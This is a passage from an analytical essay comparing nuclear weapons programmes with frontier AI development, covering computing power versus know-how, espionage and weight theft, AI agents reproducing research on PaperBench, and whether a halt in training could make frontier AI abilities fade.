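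Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times the figure for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher a month later. About six months after that, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, with roughly a hundredth of the operations. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. If so, xAI used more chips to make up for methods less refined than OpenAI's, even though some of its founders had come from OpenAI. When a company has plenty of chips, its scores alone may not reveal a gap in its know-how.

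Meta's decline is the strongest evidence in this record that computing power is not enough. DeepSeek's success suggests that veterans may not be necessary, since it had few of them and fewer chips than Meta. The two cases are compatible if the most important factor is a team that works well together, wherever its members trained.

### AI agents that reproduce research

AI may soon do much of the copying. PaperBench, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025, measures how well AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research. Each agent gets one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and must write the code from scratch, without looking at the authors' code, and run it to reproduce the paper's main results. OpenAI worked with the authors to divide the reproductions into 8,316 small items that graders could mark separately.

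The best agent in the main comparison, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21 per cent of the marks. OpenAI's o1 earned 24 per cent when its instructions kept it from stopping early. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached only 41 per cent after 48 hours of work, even with the complete paper, compared with 27 per cent for o1. The people may have fallen short mainly because they ran out of time. The authors had also clarified ambiguities in their papers, which gave everyone some relational knowledge that an ordinary reader would lack.

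These scores are far out of date as a measure of current AI. The test used a version of o1 from late 2024, and the frontier on Epoch's index rose from about 143 to 159 by April 2026. Current agents should be much better at turning a paper into working code, so a follower can now get a published method running sooner than DeepSeek's rivals could in early 2025. The scores are better treated as a minimum for current AI than as evidence of a barrier to copying.

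PaperBench covers only experiments that fit on a single modest graphics chip. An agent that does well on it shows it can follow written methods and repair small programs, but has had no chance to rescue a two-month training run on thousands of machines. Agents could gain that experience only inside the laboratories that carry out such runs, which also have the most chips for running agents. Epoch AI thinks these advantages could widen the laboratories' lead in the next few years even if the difference in computing power stays the same.

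## Where the comparison between bombs and AI holds and where it fails

In most bomb programmes, scarce material and slow practical work delayed capable followers more than missing theory did. The bomb is a good guide to AI development where scarce inputs are concerned, because AI companies depend on computing power. It is a poor guide to the pace of practical work, because AI companies can copy a finished product perfectly and repeat many of their experiments within a day.

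### The two technologies side by side

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Fissile material | Computing power |
| What a stolen copy gives | A description that somebody still has to build | A model that runs as soon as the thief has enough chips |
| A typical trial | Weeks or months to make and inspect a part; a full test destroys the weapon | Hours or days for a small experiment; months for the largest training runs |
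| How much of the work is code | The simulations, but not the materials or parts | Nearly everything except the chips and data centres |
| How often people practise | American designers have not exploded a device since 1992 | Constantly, at several competing companies |
| What a public success reveals | That a bomb is possible | That a method works, and often a product that rivals can question |

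Governments try to keep both fissile material and advanced chips from their rivals. Fissile material is easier to control because only a few large plants make it, while chips are much more widely spread. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though it expects their share to grow. Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, whereas the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen steeply every year.

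Bombs and AI differ most in what a thief gets. The Soviet team needed years to turn a stolen description into a bomb. Someone who steals an AI model's weights already has the finished product, and the owner cannot get every copy back. However, the thief cannot learn from the weights how to train the next model.

After Hiroshima the world's physicists knew that a bomb was possible, but they could not examine one. AI companies can send millions of questions to a rival's model once it is on public sale, which makes distillation possible. Even one set of figures may help them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He hesitated because it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As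 Measure of Intelligence*).

### A simple illustration of relearning time

The cost and speed of a trial matter because people regain most lost skills by trying things and seeing what goes wrong. A rough formula shows how much. Let *n* be the number of trial rounds a team needs, *d* the length of a round, and *p* the number of rounds it can run in parallel. The relearning time is then

*T* = *n* × *d* / *p*.

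All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Rounds needed | Length of a round | Rounds in parallel | Relearning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a difficult material | 30 | 1 month | 2 | 15 months |
| Improving a small AI model | 3,000 | 1 day | 100 | 30 days |
| Mastering very large training runs | 8 | 3 months | 1 | 24 months |

The software team needs a hundred times as many rounds as the factory but still finishes more than a year earlier. In this sense, AI know-how is easier to regain than a skill like making Fogbank. The advantage disappears with very large training runs, because each takes months and uses most of a company's chips.

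The formula also shows how chips can replace know-how. A less experienced team needs more rounds because it doesn't yet know what fails, but with more chips it can run more rounds at once. The formula overstates the benefit of parallel work, though, because a team often has to see one result before it can choose the next experiment.

AI companies train small models first and extrapolate from the results, so they don't have to learn everything from huge runs. This works well for some purposes, but some methods help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. A team with few chips could test such a method and reasonably decide it wasn't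 worth the trouble.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the transformer, the design behind current language models, against the older design it replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better way of balancing model size against data account for most of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, though they had to extrapolate a long way from tiny models. If they are right, a laboratory with few chips gains less from a published method than one with many, and also finds it harder to discover which methods matter.

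Much of the skill in large training runs is keeping them going. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) argue that research on model design has mainly made it possible to use more computing power, because many things break as models and chip clusters grow. Meta's engineers dealt with such failures when they trained OPT-175B.

A large training run is the part of AI development most like a bomb test, since few people have worked on one and nobody can afford many. But engineers can watch a run for weeks, stop it, and restart from an earlier saved version, whereas a bomb test gave designers only a few measurements from a single explosion.

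### Methods and computing power

Know-how is a stronger barrier if AI progress comes from better methods than if it comes from more chips. Researchers usually measure a method by how much computing power it saves. Halving the computation needed to reach a given level of ability helps a company reach it as much as doubling its number of chips.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly such savings accumulate. They combined the scores from 38 tests into one measure of ability, *C*, and related it to the computation used in training, *F*:

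*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family shared a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

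*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This is a rough central guess. The estimates from the three families were about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Three earlier Claude models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, where much of the leading companies' unpublished know-how now probably lies.

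In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The computation used by the best model grew about 5,000-fold in that time, while methods shared across the field cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.5.

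The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, so they missed the kind of progress Kaplan's examples show. They also relied on outside estimates of the computation behind most closed models, and Kaplan says such estimates for Claude have typically been too high. But their main result held when they dropped the most doubtful estimates, so it is probably right for the period they studied. Chips seem to have driven most of the progress until about 2024, and methods have become more important since.

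Chips and methods are also hard to separate, because researchers find new methods by running experiments on chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Fissile material is different, since a country with more plutonium can build more bombs but does not automatically learn to design better ones.

The more AI progress comes from better methods rather than more chips, the more the leaders' position depends on secrecy. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and a company keeps two years of its improvements to itself. A rival without them would need 36 times as many chips to match it. If an employee then explained the improvements to that rival, most of the advantage would disappear, even if the rival got no more chips. Know-how would therefore be a strong barrier only while it stayed secret, unlike computing power, which can't be leaked.

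Much of this know-how seems easy to write down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of what it removed may have been plans or results rather than methods. But knowledge that a company can delete from a report is explicit, and in Collins's terms it is relational knowledge that the company prefers not to share.

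### What nuclear espionage suggests about AI

Spies would matter most if AI advances depended on a few simple ideas, comparable to the warning that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. They would have little useful to report if progress came mainly from building larger data centres.

Spies can also convey detailed engineering if they send enough material. Spies in the Manhattan Project delivered roughly 10,000 pages of technical material. An AI company's code, data and experiment logs would fill far more pages but fit on a small drive.

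Secrecy and control of materials together limited the spread of the bomb. Information from spies about plutonium and implosion helped the Soviet Union cope with its shortage of good uranium ore. Similarly, a company that is short of chips gains most from stolen methods that save computing power, so governments that restrict chips have an extra reason to care about leaks.

Researchers' sense of which ideas are worth trying, often called taste, is much harder to steal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2016 that doctoral students learn it partly by watching an adviser's face when they propose a problem. A spy could try to write such reactions down, or persuade an experienced researcher to change sides. The Soviet Union got several of its spies home but did not fully trust them, so it made less use of their experience than it could have.

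People who leak AI secrets would probably have different motives from the atomic spies, most of whom believed in communism and risked prison or death. AI research happens mainly in private companies, where the penalties for leaking are often milder and the rewards larger, so money is likely to matter more. Some people might also act out of patriotism or a belief that software should be free for everyone.

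A theft could also make a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model in which rival teams take more risks when the race is close and they dislike each other. Theft narrows the lead and increases the dislike, though in other models an even race is sometimes safer than a very uneven one. Precautions against spies can also do harm. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, on unproven allegations, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a powerful model is safe.

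The lessons are plausible, but they come from a few spies in one programme, and historians still disagree about how much time the spies saved.

### Does the know-how spread or stay with the team?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI knowledge spreads easily. Researchers publish a lot and change jobs often, and American trade-secret law does not cover the general skill and experience they take with them. The article adds that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

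Know-how can also spread without a leak when others find the same answer independently. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians secretly invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a key. American academics reinvented it within a few years and published it.

The falling amount of computation needed to match an earlier AI model seems to support the same conclusion. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, found that this amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, far above the estimate by Ho and colleagues. A reader of the post objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models, especially Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. This is a good objection to treating the figure as a measure of how fast methods improve.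 But a follower does not have to copy the leader's inefficiency, so catching up with an inefficient leader can take that little computation.

Mertens and colleagues, however, found lasting differences between companies. Some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others to reach the same score, mostly with smaller models. They concluded that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that this could happen because a company may have data that nobody else has, or improvements that work only with its own combination of models, chips and software. A rival who learned about such an improvement might gain little from it, much as a laser builder gained little from a colleague's partial description.

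These differences do not show that what rivals lack is tacit knowledge. A company's advantage in the study could come from better data or from copying a stronger model's outputs, and a thief could take either. Efficiency also varied widely within each company. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for release dates, the most efficient tenth of models from the main developers got at least 41 times as much out of their computation as the least efficient tenth. Some of this variation reflects the models' different purposes, but it also suggests that companies cannot reliably reproduce their own best work. Their know-how may be more an ability to run many experiments and keep the good results than a recipe that rivals lack.

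The lags of several months between leaders and followers fit a middle position, in which know-how gives the leaders a real advantage but most of it soon leaks or becomes obvious to competent rivals. The leaders stay ahead because they keep developing new know-how.

### When AI systems do the research

Once AI models do the research, tacit knowledge may no longer move only with people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by May 2026. Anthropic compares the change to an employee's career, in which junior staff carry out tasks that others have defined, more experienced staff design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. If an AI model could do the senior work well, the judgement that work requires would be stored in a file.

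*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reviews philosophers' disagreement about whether a neural network can have tacit knowledge. Céline Budding argues that language models can acquire it in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, although Davies himself denied this of neural networks. Collins and Simon Thorne place collective tacit knowledge in human communities instead. The definition hardly matters for copying. If a model reliably picks good experiments and its developers cannot say how, its skill is unwritten in the ordinary sense, but a copy of the model will have it too.

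Models may also learn skills from how people work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unstated knowledge from their behaviour and help pass it on to novices. AI researchers leave an unusually full record of their work in code, messages and experiment logs, so their habits should be easier to learn from than those of a plutonium machinist.

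A thief would still need chips to use the stolen researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments. If a stolen model gave a laboratory ten times as much labour and no more chips, its progress would speed up about 3.5 times. With ten times as much of both, it would speed up tenfold. The exponents are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because ideas are of little use to a team that cannot test them. The original owner would have the same AI researcher and more chips, so it could stay ahead.

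Some of the knowledge would also be missing from the stolen file. An AI that does research at a leading company works with the company's data, its records of failed experiments and staff who know why earlier teams made their choices. A copy without these would be like an excellent new employee with no colleagues. Stealing the records along with the weights would fill much of this gap, and a government that could steal one might well be able to steal the other.

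Human skill could decline at AI companies. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes newcomers as working for experts in exchange for teaching. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will learn enough to judge its results. The weapons laboratories lost practice because testing stopped, but staff at an AI company could lose it even while the company is at its busiest.

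### Could a halt uninvent frontier AI?

If governments stopped all frontier training for two generations but the existing weights, papers and code survived, the abilities of existing models would not be uninvented. A warhead needs new parts as it ages, but a model's files last as long as somebody keeps copying them. Running them would require working computers and perhaps new software, which a computer industry could routinely supply.

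The skill of training new models would fade. By the end, nobody would have experience rescuing a failing training run on thousands of machines or judging how far to trust a small trial. The papers left by people who had done this work would omit some of what they knew, as the British veterans' manual did. They could also miss something like the Fogbank impurity, if an unnoticed quirk in an old model's training data had given it some ability. But a later team could compare its own model with the old one, and could ask the old one to explain the records.

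If the computer industry carried on, recovering the old frontier would probably be quick. In the hypothetical example, a team needed eight rounds of three months each to master very large runs. With chips a hundred times as fast, each round would take about a day, and all eight would take just over a week. Moving beyond the old frontier would be slower, because the largest affordable runs would again take months.

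A halt of a few years would leave most of the experienced people available. It might still have an effect like that of the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when designers came to trust their computer codes too much. Researchers limited to small experiments could become overconfident about how a much larger model would behave, and discover their mistake only when they trained one.

Uninvention would become more realistic if people also deleted the weights and stopped making advanced chips. Chip factories resemble bomb factories in that their engineers learn through slow physical trials, and their skills would fade if the factories closed. But phones, cars and ordinary computers need chips too, so the industry would probably outlast a ban on frontier AI, much as nuclear power would preserve centrifuge skills. Deleting the weights would destroy the most knowledge if AI had been doing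 the research for decades, because the papers would survive but there might be no people left with good research judgement.
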